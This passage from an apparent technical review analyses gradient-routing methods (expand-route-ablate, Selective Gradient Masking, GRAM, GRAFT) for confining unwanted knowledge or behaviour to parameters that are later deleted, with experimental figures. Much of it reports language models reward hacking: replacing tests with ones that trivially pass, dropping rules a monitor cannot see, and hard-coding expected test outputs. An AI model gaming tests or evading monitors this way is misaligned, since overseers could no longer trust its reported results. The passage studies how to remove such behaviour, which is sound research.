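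This probably explains an early failure. Cloud and colleagues developed a procedure called expand, route, ablate, which adds new parameters to a model, routes the unwanted examples into them, and then deletes those parameters. Their main experiments used it while training models from scratch. They also tried several ways of using it to make an already trained model unlearn things through fine-tuning, but none worked. They were not surprised, and suspected that the procedure comes too late once a model has settled on how to represent a concept, though they allowed that they might have lacked imagination. They gave no figures for these attempts.

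A model that knows virology already predicts most virology text well, so further training on that text produces small gradients, and the new parameters learn only what the model was still missing. Deleting them removes only that. For the method to work, the existing knowledge would have to move from the old weights into the new ones, but moving it would not lower the training loss, since the model predicts the text equally well wherever the knowledge is stored.

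Ward and colleagues' later success with adapters on a frozen model does not contradict this failure, because most of the cheating they removed was learned after they attached the adapters.

It is not always clear whether an adapter has taught a model something new. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, argue that supervised fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities that a pretrained model already has. If so, an adapter that appears to teach a dangerous skill may mostly make the model readier to use it, and a good prompt might still bring out the skill after the adapter is deleted. The base model of Ward and colleagues, for instance, already used every main kind of cheat occasionally. Restoring that base rate may be enough for a behaviour like cheating, where the aim is to make it rare, but deleting the adapter may not be enough for knowledge of dangerous biology.

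### Whether deleting any part would do

Deleting one of two adapters, or a reserved group of neurons, removes only part of what the model learned, unlike the complete deletions discussed so far. An arbitrary partial deletion might happen to remove a behaviour if fine-tuning stored it in a few places, but if fine-tuning stored it redundantly, the remaining part might still produce it.

Yu and colleagues found that the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights are highly redundant. They took the difference between each fine-tuned weight and its pretrained value, set a random fraction *p* of these differences to zero, and multiplied the rest by 1/(1 − *p*). Dropping 90% of the differences barely affected performance, and some of the larger models still performed well with 99% dropped. Without the multiplication, dropping only 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance.

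The multiplication matters because each output of a layer is a sum over many weights. Dropping a random 90% of the differences leaves about a tenth of their combined effect, and multiplying the rest by ten restores it, with some noise. If 4,096 differences contribute equally and in the same direction, the typical error is about 5% of their total effect when 90% are dropped and 16% when 99% are. The noise is worse if the contributions partly cancel. Without the multiplication, random deletion is therefore much like scaling down the whole change, which weakens every behaviour.

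*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) refines this explanation. It compares random dropping with two biased versions. One treats positive and negative differences unequally, and the other multiplies each difference by its gradient and treats positive and negative products unequally. The paper concludes that dropping preserves performance as long as it is random with respect to that product. To a first approximation, the product is a weight's contribution to the change in loss, so a deletion removes a behaviour selectively only if it disproportionately deletes the weights that contribute to that behaviour.

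More recent models are less redundant. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 to 14 million mathematics examples. The weight differences more than quadrupled in average size, from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and became harder to compress. Yu and colleagues had already noticed that their method failed after continued pretraining, where the differences could reach about 0.03.

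Li and colleagues also kept a random eighth of the differences in several heavily fine-tuned models, which erased an average of 86% of the gains from fine-tuning. One model fell from 88.9% to 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, close to its base model's 5.5%. Keeping the largest eighth instead gave 45.6%. If the remaining differences were not scaled up to compensate, their smaller total size may explain some of the loss. Either way, an arbitrary deletion large enough to remove a behaviour from such a model would also remove most of the other skills it gained from fine-tuning.

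Adapters are similarly redundant in some ways and fragile in others. On Mistral-7B, David and colleagues rounded an adapter's values to about one bit each and kept 86% of its gain in mathematics. A second compression scheme reproduced the original values slightly more accurately but kept only 3% of the gain, because it had deleted a few rows of the adapter's matrices. How far an adapter can be compressed also depends on the base model. Keeping 90% of the gain from the same mathematics data took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.03 on a version of the model specialised in mathematics.

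Another of their experiments comes closer to removing an unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with correct final answers but explanations taken from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.8%. They then split the adapter's change into 16 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and deleted some of them.

| What they kept of the adapter | Accuracy on GSM8K |
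|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 77.6% |
| All 16 pieces | 23.8% |
| All but the largest piece | 30.9% |
| Only the largest piece | 42.8% |
| A random one-dimensional slice | 80.1% |

The full adapter lowered the model's score by 54 points. The largest piece alone lowered it by 35, and the other 15 pieces together lowered it by 47. Their effects overlap heavily, so deleting either part left most of the damage. Keeping only a random slice of the adapter removed the damage, presumably because so little of the adapter remained.

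Deletion can work better when measurements guide the choice of what to remove. When David and colleagues tried every run of neighbouring pieces, the largest ones were generally harmful, while some of those in the middle improved on the base model. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) takes a similar approach to safety, using a distance measure to find and remove the adapter layers that make a model less safe. Both methods involve looking for the unwanted learning after training, whereas routing is meant to determine in advance where it will go.

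The way an adapter is trained also affects how well it survives partial deletion. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025), adapters trained on a progressive schedule had 10% higher accuracy on an image task than ordinary LoRA adapters after half of their parameters were set to zero. If a skill survives a deletion, that is weak evidence that the deleted part held something else, because the remaining parameters may also hold the skill.

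This suggests a check for models with two equal adapters. If both have learned similar things, deleting one halves the change they make to the model, and cheating may fall mostly for that reason. Doubling the remaining adapter's output should then bring much of the cheating back, but it should bring back little if routing has kept cheating out of that adapter. The result would need careful interpretation, because doubling the output may also disrupt the model in other ways.

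## Gradient routing and the absorption of unlabelled data

A frozen base model lacks knowledge of virology only if accurate labels kept virology out of its training. Gradient routing depends less on labels. The model trains on all the text, with the removable part present from the first step, and the labels determine only which parameters each example can change. An unlabelled virology article can still change every parameter. Even so, in several experiments gradient routing worked much better than filtering when labels were missing, and the usual explanation is absorption.

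### Three versions of the method

Training software computes gradients by working backwards through the network's operations. In the general form of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, each training example has a set of weights that multiply the gradient at chosen points along the way. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a weight of 0 blocks it at that point. These weights do not change the model's prediction for the example.

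In their main test on language models, Cloud and colleagues used the expand, route, ablate procedure to train a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. The unwanted stories, about a fifth of the total, were those that mention forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added neurons to certain layers. On selected words of the unwanted stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that most of the learning went to the new ones. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

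This version blocks gradients at the outputs of neurons. Earlier layers therefore receive no gradient through the blocked neurons and learn less well. The weights that carry those outputs onward still learn from the unwanted text, so some of what they learn reaches the kept part. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems with a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of the kept parameters to zero. When they compared the two versions on Wikipedia text, the older one finished training with roughly the losses that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through its own training.

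Selective Gradient Masking also needs a sample of text confidently identified as free of the unwanted subject. The model trains on this sample with the removable part switched off. The whole model trains on all remaining text, which is treated as unlabelled.

Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The model has a core that always runs and is kept, plus a removable module for each restricted subject. A virology batch, for example, runs through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it, while the core learns with a set probability, 0.3 in the experiment on children's stories and 0.5 in the larger models. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module takes part in half the batches for the stories and a fifth for the larger models. Another setting controls how often the restricted subjects come up in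 training.

| Method | Text labelled as unwanted | Text labelled as wanted | Unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand, route, ablate | The whole model runs, and the original neurons in chosen layers learn at a reduced rate | The whole model runs and learns | Same as wanted text |
| Selective Gradient Masking | The whole model runs, and only the removable part learns | Only the kept part runs and learns | The whole model runs and learns |
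| GRAM | The core and one module run. The module always learns, the core sometimes | The core runs and learns, sometimes with a random module | The core and all modules run and learn |

Anchor updates, which are training steps with the removable part switched off, matter a good deal. When Roland and colleagues activated a random module on every batch of general stories, the core was never trained on those stories by itself. Its compute ratio on them fell to 0.79 with all the modules removed, compared with about 0.93 when a module was active on around half of the batches. So if modules are always active, either they take up some ordinary learning or the core depends on them, much as the capacity account predicts. Training the core by itself part of the time prevents most of this.

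### The absorption conjecture

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing a small set of examples seemed to localize a broader ability. Their conjecture has three steps:

1. Routing some examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider range of related examples.
2. Those features contribute to the model's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, so the errors on them are smaller.
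3. Because little error remains, the rest of the model does not learn the same features.

They add that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it.

The second step matters because, in the formula for a small training step, the kept part's contribution depends on its own gradients and on the strength of the push from the loss. Larger gradients in the removable part therefore reduce that contribution only on later steps, by leaving less error to correct.

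As a hypothetical example, suppose the squared gradient on Spanish text is 1 in the kept part and 0.03 in a removable part that has not specialised. If both parts have the same learning rate and training continues until the error is gone, the kept part corrects 97% of it. If training on labelled Spanish text has already raised the removable part's squared gradient to 1, each part corrects half of the error, and training takes about half as many steps. If the specialised part had also removed 80% of the error before training on any unlabelled Spanish text, the kept part would correct half of the remaining 20%, or 10% of the original error.

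Ward and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms and use "absorption" only for the first, in which a smaller share of each update goes to the kept part. They call the second "inoculation", in which the removable part already makes the example likely, so the updates themselves are smaller. By those definitions, the second and third steps of the original conjecture describe inoculation. Either mechanism would keep what the model learns from unlabelled data out of the kept part, so its absence after deletion doesn't show which mechanism was responsible.

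Both accounts require labelled examples to have specialised the removable part first. The capacity account instead predicts that a larger part should absorb more. Absorption should also be selective, so that a part specialised in Spanish absorbs unlabelled Spanish but leaves unlabelled English to the rest of the model.

Early support came from the forest stories. Cloud and colleagues hid the labels of some stories at random and treated those stories as wanted text. Whenever labels were missing, deleting the routed neurons raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. The model also got worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

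Cloud and colleagues contrast this with DEMix, an older design in which each subject has its own expert and only one expert per layer runs at a time. Unlabelled forest stories ran through the expert for ordinary stories, which learned about forests from them. Unless every label was present, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the other expert had trained on far more text. They take this as a sign that the removable part must take part in predictions on unlabelled text. But the capacity account also predicts this, since a part that doesn't run receives no gradient.

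### How much reaches the kept part

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of what a model learns from unlabelled data ends up in the parameters that are kept. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In each block, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons were removable. They left a random fraction of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

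To express the result as an amount of learning, they also trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them the Spanish loss to expect from any given number of Spanish tokens. They defined leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed run

where the loss is that of the routed model after deletion. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000, so leakage was about 0.007. Across all runs with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02. For filtering it is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed examples like any other model.

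Spare capacity does not easily explain these values. The removable part made up about 3% of each block, so if it had absorbed unlabelled Spanish only in proportion to its size, nearly all of that learning would have happened in the kept part.

The trend with model size also favours absorption. Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement in models from 8 million to 64 million parameters and reserved the same number of neurons in each, which was an eighth of the MLP neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. Leakage fell as the models grew, though it should have risen if the reserved fraction were what mattered. The largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so its removable part had been trained on far more labelled Spanish. This fits absorption, which needs prior specialisation, but it means that the trend may come from the amount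 of data and not the size of the model.

The very low values probably understate how much Spanish was left. A model learns fastest from its first examples of a language, so one that has learned from under 1% of the tokens may have closed much more than 1% of the gap in loss. Deletion can also leave a model assigning far too low a probability to some words, which raises the loss without removing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other bilingual results by training one extra number per vocabulary item after deletion, but they did not do so when they measured leakage.

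Calibration explains only part of the effect. Even with the correction, the routed model had a higher Spanish loss than a filtered model at every nonzero level of missing labels. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the routed model nearly matched a perfectly filtered model on Spanish, but it was worse at English, performing about as well as the model whose filter missed 1% of the Spanish had after 80% of its training.

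Anchor updates make the result harder to interpret. In these updates, the model trained on a quarter of the English stories with the removable part switched off, but it always trained on Spanish stories with that part switched on. The configuration that remains after deletion was therefore trained only on English. The kept part could have learned some Spanish that works only in combination with the removable part. This knowledge would not count as leakage, although further training might make it usable again.

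The labels on that quarter of the English were also always correct, so a missed Spanish story could end up in the unlabelled group but never in the sample that trained the kept part alone. This held even when Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of labelling error. Routing removed Spanish better than filtering did unless every Spanish story was labelled as such, and its advantage was largest when 40% to 80% were. A developer could not expect the same results if unwanted text got into the anchor updates, because the removable part is absent from those steps and cannot absorb it.

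### Evidence from gradients

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients of a trained bilingual model. Spanish test stories produced larger gradients in the removable part than in the kept part, relative to the size of the parameters, while English stories did the reverse. The removable part also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, which spare capacity alone gives no reason to expect.

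However, this model was trained with perfect labels, so Spanish stories had updated almost nothing except the removable part and the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). The measurement therefore shows how the model would respond to its first unlabelled Spanish story after such training. In a run with missing labels, unlabelled Spanish updates the kept part from the beginning, before the removable part has had time to specialise. Measuring the gradients throughout such a run would test whether the same separation develops.

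The kept part's gradients fit the conjecture less well. They were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. If the removable part were sparing the rest of the model from learning Spanish, one would expect the kept part's gradients to be small on Spanish text. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent with the low rate of leakage, so they caution that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

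The direction of the gradients could matter in at least two ways. Gradients from different Spanish stories might point in different directions and mostly cancel out, or they might point in a direction that improves Spanish only while the removable part is switched on. One could distinguish these by updating only the kept part on a batch of Spanish stories, then measuring the loss on other Spanish stories with and without the removable part. If the loss fell only with the removable part switched on, the kept part would be learning to work with it rather than learning Spanish independently.

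Ward and colleagues compared gradient norms in exploratory runs in toy reinforcement-learning environments and did not find a strong separation. The norms differed much less between the two adapters than in the bilingual model. They give no figures and no other details of the runs, so this is weak evidence against absorption, but they also describe their own evidence for it as weak. Their setup was quite different from the bilingual model's. The adapters were equal in size and sat on a frozen model, and every unflagged attempt updated both. A cheat in a toy environment can be as simple as adding a particular word, which may not require the rich features that a language does.

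In reinforcement learning, unflagged cheating could also be rare after deletion because the model seldom tried it during training, which would leave little to absorb. A model that already earns its reward through flagged cheating has less to gain from other cheats, so it may rarely try them. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. It can't happen in pretraining, where the text is fixed and the model sees the unlabelled Spanish whatever it has learned, so the bilingual experiment is a cleaner test of absorption.

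### Training with half of the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on more realistic subjects. They trained models of 400 million parameters on general text, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, and removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering and FT-LoRA, which trains adapters on a frozen base, treated unlabelled text as general text. For unlabelled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules. The table shows compute ratios averaged over three runs, measured with every module or adapter deleted.

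| Method | General text | Removed subjects | Removed ÷ general |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | Not stated | 0.85 | Not stated |

GRAM was slightly worse at general text, but much too slightly to explain the gap on the removed subjects.

Blocked updates also do not explain why the core was worse at virology than the filtered model. Labelled virology batches updated the core half of the time, and GRAM drew labelled virology three times as often as its share of the data would imply. If the oversampling applied only to labelled text, the core received about two and a half times as many virology updates as the filtered model did. Many of these came from repeated text, which teaches less than new text, but the core still had more opportunity to learn virology. Something about training alongside an active virology module must have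 caused the gap.

This could be explained by absorption, where the core never learned most of the virology, or by dependence, where it learned some virology in a form that fails without the virology module. Dependence is possible because the module was active whenever the core trained on virology, so the core may have learned to supply only what the module lacked. A relearning test on the half-labelled models could help to separate these explanations, since the core should recover virology quickly if its knowledge fails only because the module is missing.

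Roland and colleagues also had to change the architecture to get good results. They shrank the core to 95% of the size of the ordinary model's MLP and each module to 1.25%, about an eighth of a module's usual size. They don't explain why this was necessary. A likely reason is that half of the training text now ran through all four modules, and about 99% of that text was general. Large modules would have absorbed much of the general learning, and deleting them would have removed it. If so, the capacity account is partly right, because modules that are active on all text absorb some of everything. It still doesn't explain why deleting modules this small removed so much of the virology and so little of the general knowledge.

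In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues say that modules unrelated to a piece of text learn far less from it than the relevant module does. They infer this from the large drop in performance after deletion. But in this experiment they deleted all four modules at once, so we can't tell from the drop which module contained the virology knowledge. Deleting only the virology module and, separately, only the other three would test the claim. If absorption is selective, the first deletion should cause nearly all of the loss in virology performance. In the paper, they attribute the result to absorption but leave open whether direct investigation would confirm that explanation.

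### Labels that miss things systematically

In the experiments on forests, Spanish and restricted subjects, labels were missing at random, so each unlabelled example closely resembled many labelled ones. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, so absorption would have to extend from the kinds they catch to the kinds they miss. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

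Cloud and colleagues found some generalization of this sort. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and routed only its predictions of the word "California". In 13 middle layers, these predictions could train only the weights that write to a single dimension of the residual stream, the list of numbers through which a transformer's blocks pass information to one another. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, none of which they had routed. Spare capacity would not explain why the dimension aligned with the names of states in particular. The result supports the first step of the conjecture, since routing one word created a feature relevant to others. But it does not test the third step, because the model could also have represented the same states elsewhere.

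They also tried to remove virology from a model of 700 million parameters by routing only 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model generally, raising loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. A selective effect appeared only after they had repaired the model with further training on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples. Loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text. The rise on virology text was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed items, so the effect extended well beyond the labelled words.

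A small reinforcement-learning experiment is harder to interpret. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid with two kinds of goal, a diamond and a ghost, and routed each to its own expert. Labels were available in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which. With labels for 5% of the goal squares, the diamond expert performed about as well as other methods with six times as many. But they had also trained a gate to choose the matching expert whenever a label was available. The gate could have directed learning to the right expert in unlabelled episodes too, so absorption may not explain the success.

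The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues used the most realistic labels. They trained models of 254 million parameters and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, but the classifier files them under other subjects. The researchers trained one filtered model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is the fraction by which one could cut an ordinary model's training compute and still match that model's loss.

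| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative values arise because the filtered models spent the saved training on more general text.

The first filtered model trained on medicine and chemistry articles and learned roughly as much biology as an ordinary model with 5% of the compute. The routed model's kept part trained on the same kinds of article but only matched an ordinary model with 1% of the compute, as expected if the removable part had absorbed the biology in those articles. The penalties also increase with closeness to biology, from 5% on general subjects to 38% on related ones. Still, the 38% penalty is a substantial loss of knowledge that developers would want to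 keep. The 1% figure is approximate because the smallest model used to convert loss to compute had about 1.8% of the largest model's compute.

However, much of the missing biology was never in the removable part. Before deletion, the routed model already had a penalty of 85% on biology. Labelled biology articles could change only one attention head and 64 neurons per block, and the full model learned little from them. Shilov and colleagues also trained a looser variant with four times as many reserved neurons. There, biology articles could also update the word embeddings and each MLP's output weights, which deletion leaves in place. The penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. This variant had therefore learned a good deal of biology, and deletion removed most of it.

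## The same added parameters with routing switched off

Most of the comparisons so far are between a routed model and one trained on filtered data. The filtered model has no removable part, so these comparisons can't show whether a difference comes from the labels or from deleting some of the parameters that learned during training. Cloud and colleagues also compared their method with an unlearning technique and with DEMix, but their main comparisons did not include a model with the same added neurons trained with the labels ignored. Ward and colleagues included that control in all three of their main experiments, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether the labels matter.

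### How GRAFT uses the labels

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT, for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. It attaches two equal MLP adapters to a frozen model. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, each round of training has five steps:

1. With both adapters switched on, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 arithmetic problems.
2. The monitor flags every attempt that replaced the test with one that trivially passes. It misses all other kinds of cheating.
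3. With only the kept adapter switched on, the model makes 64 attempts at programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, in a version that leaves no room for cheating.
4. The training software scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem.
5. Unflagged arithmetic attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, at double strength. The puzzle attempts are the anchor updates, and they update only the kept adapter.

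After the last round, the researchers delete the removable adapter.

The scoring needs some care. GRAFT modifies a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, which makes an attempt more likely if it beats the average for its problem and less likely if it falls short. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of that average:

score = (reward − mean reward of the unflagged attempts) / (standard deviation of all the rewards + ε)

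where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that 6 of the 16 attempts are flagged cheats with full reward, 5 are honest solutions with full reward, and 5 fail. The ordinary average is 11/16, or 0.69. Before the division, each honest solution would score +0.31 and each failure −0.69, so the ten attempts that train the kept adapter would add up to about −1.9. That adapter would be pushed away from its own attempts more than towards them, which Ward and colleagues found bad for the stability of the model that remains after deletion. With the flagged attempts left out, the average is 0.5 and the ten scores add up to zero.

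In the unrouted control, the researchers use the same two adapters and still delete one at the end, but they ignore the monitor during training.

| Type of attempt | GRAFT | Unrouted control |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Only the removable adapter learns, at double strength | Both adapters learn |
| Unflagged | Both adapters learn | Both adapters learn |
| Anchor | Only the kept adapter runs and learns | Not specified |

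The labels in GRAFT block updates to the kept adapter, double updates to the removable one and change the average used for scoring. The control switches off all three at once, so it measures their joint effect. Ward and colleagues do not report a run with the same number of flags placed on random attempts. Such a run would help isolate the effect of the information in the labels, because it would keep the blocking, doubling and rescoring but make them unrelated to cheating.

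### Results on the arithmetic game

After GRAFT training and deletion, the model cheated on 1.6% of attempts, averaged over eight training runs, compared with 4.7% for the base model. The unrouted control cheated on roughly 22%, averaged over three runs. The control's odds of cheating were about 17 times those of the routed model.

Ward and colleagues measured skill on a version of the game in which cheating is impossible. The base model solved 60.2% of these problems and the GRAFT model solved 79.2%, although elsewhere they report an average gain of roughly 16 percentage points. The control did about as well as the GRAFT model, so the GRAFT model didn't avoid cheating simply by having learned less.

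Deleting an adapter of the same size from a model trained on the same task left far more cheating when the labels had not been used for routing. This is strong evidence against the simplest capacity account, which holds that any removable adapter present during training would absorb the cheating. But the control deleted only half of the spare capacity, because the adapter that remained was also new.

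The experiment also mainly tests the narrow version of the routing account, because only one cheat, replacing the test, became common during GRAFT training, and the monitor detected every instance of it.

Using a monitor in the ordinary way gave a much worse result. When Ward and colleagues took reward away from flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once. The monitor could not detect this, so a developer relying on it would have thought the model was honest.

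In a variant of the game, only half of the prompts made cheating possible. Every method reached about the same level of honest skill, and the GRAFT model still cheated less than the unrouted control. But inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT without any removable parameters. This technique adds text asking for or permitting cheating to the prompt during training, and leaves it out afterwards.

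### What the arithmetic control leaves open

Ward and colleagues do not report how often the control cheated before they deleted an adapter, so the effect of the deletion is unknown. The 22% matches an even split only if the control's full model cheated on about 62% of attempts.

The control's rate of cheating before deletion is missing, but the GRAFT model's is one guide to it. Before deletion, the GRAFT model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Together, its adapters were trained towards cheating about as strongly as the control's, because GRAFT doubles the updates that it confines to one adapter. If we assume that the two full models behaved similarly, deletion undid only about a third of the control's change in log-odds.

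Deletion probably removed less than half of the honest arithmetic skill the control gained in training. If it had removed half, the control's final success rate of 79% would imply about 91% before deletion. That seems too high, because GRAFT's 79% already matched the best of the other methods, some of which delete nothing. The two adapters may have learned much the same arithmetic, so that either one was enough to solve most of the problems. If they overlapped as much on cheating, the control's full model may not have cheated much more than 22% of the time.

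The model trained without any intervention is a poor substitute for the missing measurement. It cheated on most attempts, but two of its three training runs collapsed, leaving it far worse at honest arithmetic than the base model. Its learning rate was also 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, three times the 1.67 × 10<sup>−4</sup> used for GRAFT and the unrouted control. The gap between this model and the control therefore reflects the higher learning rate and less stable training as well as the deletion.

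The comparison between GRAFT and its control does not have this problem, since both used the same learning rate. Ward and colleagues chose rates based on the reward a developer could observe and the share of attempts the monitor flagged. A rate that suits GRAFT may not be the best one for the control, but this alone seems unlikely to produce a gap as large as 1.6% versus 22%.

It is also unclear whether the control kept the anchor updates. That hardly matters in this experiment, because Ward and colleagues trained GRAFT both with and without them, so the control has a matching routed model either way. Both routed models cheated on less than 2% of attempts. The one without anchor updates cheated on 0.4% of attempts and solved 77.8% of the honest problems, averaged over three runs.

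Both also cheated less than the base model. Deletion alone does not explain this, because removing everything that training added would only return the model to the base rate of 4.7%. The kept adapter must have learned something that makes cheating less likely. The simplest explanation is that it became better at honest arithmetic, since a model that can find the answer gains less from cheating. This would also reduce cheating in the control, but the cheating that remained there outweighed the effect.

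### Cheating on other coding tasks

Ward and colleagues then tested the models trained on the arithmetic game with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and with a set of problems from LeetCode. In both, the models could cheat by editing the tests. None of the models had practised cheating on these problems, so this checks whether a general tendency to cheat remains after deletion.

The table adds up the different kinds of cheating in each setting. The last row is calculated from the other numbers and shows the rate a model would have if it rose from the base rate to the full GRAFT model's rate and then lost half of that change in log-odds.

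| | Arithmetic game | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38%, counting only replaced tests | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Unrouted control after deletion | About 22% | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| Half of the change undone | 15% | 3.5% | 23% |

On HumanEval and LeetCode, the control is close to the result expected from an even split. GRAFT is close to the base model, as expected if the cheating was in the removable adapter. The control's agreement could be partly luck, because the full GRAFT model varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 15.1 on LeetCode. The calculation also again assumes that the control's full model cheated as often as GRAFT's. Still, these results fit the spreading account better than the idea that spare capacity removes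 cheating by itself.

On LeetCode, the most common cheat was to write a program that returns the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the problem. This cheat is impossible in the arithmetic game, where each prompt is a single problem with no hidden tests. The full GRAFT model used it on 30.8% of LeetCode attempts, compared with 8.8% for the base model. After deletion, the rate was 7.6%, compared with 19.1% for the control. So the removable adapter, which learned from one flagged cheat, also held a tendency to use a quite different one, and very little of that tendency remained in the kept adapter.

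This generalization had limits. Ward and colleagues tried five versions of the prompts that looked less like the training prompts, and the full model cheated noticeably more than the base model on only one. On the other four, its cheating rate was within about two percentage points of the base model's, so there was almost no added cheating to remove, and deleting the adapter made the model 3 to 7 points worse at the task.

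The control did slightly better than GRAFT at honest work on HumanEval (72.5% against 68.9%) and slightly worse on LeetCode (29.0% against 31.3%). A model trained only on the anchor puzzles beat both, with 75.1% and 46.4%, and cheated no more than the base model. Someone who cared mainly about these two tasks would have done best to skip training on the arithmetic game, which is useful here as a test of which parameters absorbed the cheating.

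### Six small environments

Unflagged cheating never became common during GRAFT training on the arithmetic game. Ward and colleagues designed six simpler tasks in which it could become common, and trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on each.

One task asks short questions about household objects, such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and on color questions the model earns an extra 0.1 for each of four pointless words: "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches all of these except "indeed". The other tasks involve repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list, naming the country a city is in, and answering questions under one of two personas. In each, half of the prompts offer no reward for cheating, and the monitor misses one form of the cheat.

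With no intervention, the models learned both the visible and the invisible forms of the cheat. The unrouted control also learned both, and still showed them after one of its two adapters was deleted. The comparison between the two is fairer here than in the arithmetic game, because all the methods used the same adapters and learning rate. We would expect the cheat to survive the deletion if training had made it nearly certain, because half of a very large change in log-odds is still large.

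In the deployed configuration, GRAFT cheated less than any other method, and it did better than the base model at the intended tasks. In some of these environments, the full model kept using the invisible cheats throughout training. Each such attempt updated both adapters, so the kept adapter could have learned them too. These runs therefore show more than the arithmetic game did, because blocking flagged updates cannot by itself explain why so little unflagged cheating remained.

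The anchor updates complicate the comparison more here than in the arithmetic game. The researchers had no separate task on which such a small model could not cheat, so they used the same task with only the kept adapter switched on and removed the reward when the monitor flagged an attempt. These attempts made up a fifth of all attempts in GRAFT training, and they directly trained the deployed configuration not to use the visible cheats. If the control ignored the monitor completely, it did not get this training, and some of GRAFT's advantage would come from ordinary penalties.

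Two further experiments suggest that the penalties were not essential. When Ward and colleagues left out the anchor updates, the deployed models still hardly ever cheated. However, their performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two environments and below the base model's in a third, so some may have avoided cheating only because they could no longer do much. In another set of runs, the anchor updates used only prompts on which cheating earned nothing, so no penalty was needed. The deployed models did not cheat, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. They also improved at the task, though this may have come from the anchor prompts.

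The researchers also weakened the monitor so that it flagged each visible cheat with a probability of 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. This moves GRAFT closer to its own control, because with no flags every attempt in the main batch would update both adapters. At every level, GRAFT cheated less than a model trained with penalties, and it often cheated much less than a model with no intervention, even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the visible cheats. A few labels therefore seem able to reduce cheating a lot, at least when the monitor misses visible cheats at random. This reduction often came with a worse result on the intended task.

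Routing does not always work, even in tasks this simple. In the addition task, the monitor normally catches answers that contain "indeed" and misses those with only the other three words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The swapped monitor follows the same rule as the one in the household-objects task, where GRAFT worked well. So knowing which cheats a monitor misses is not enough to predict whether the removable adapter will absorb them.

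In some of the small environments, cheating in the deployed configuration fell only after the full model's reward had levelled off. Absorption could explain this delay if the removable adapter had to specialise before it could take over, but so could a slower effect of the penalties in the anchor updates. In either case, stopping training as soon as the reward levelled off and then deleting the adapter would have left a model that cheated more.

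### A larger model asked to cheat

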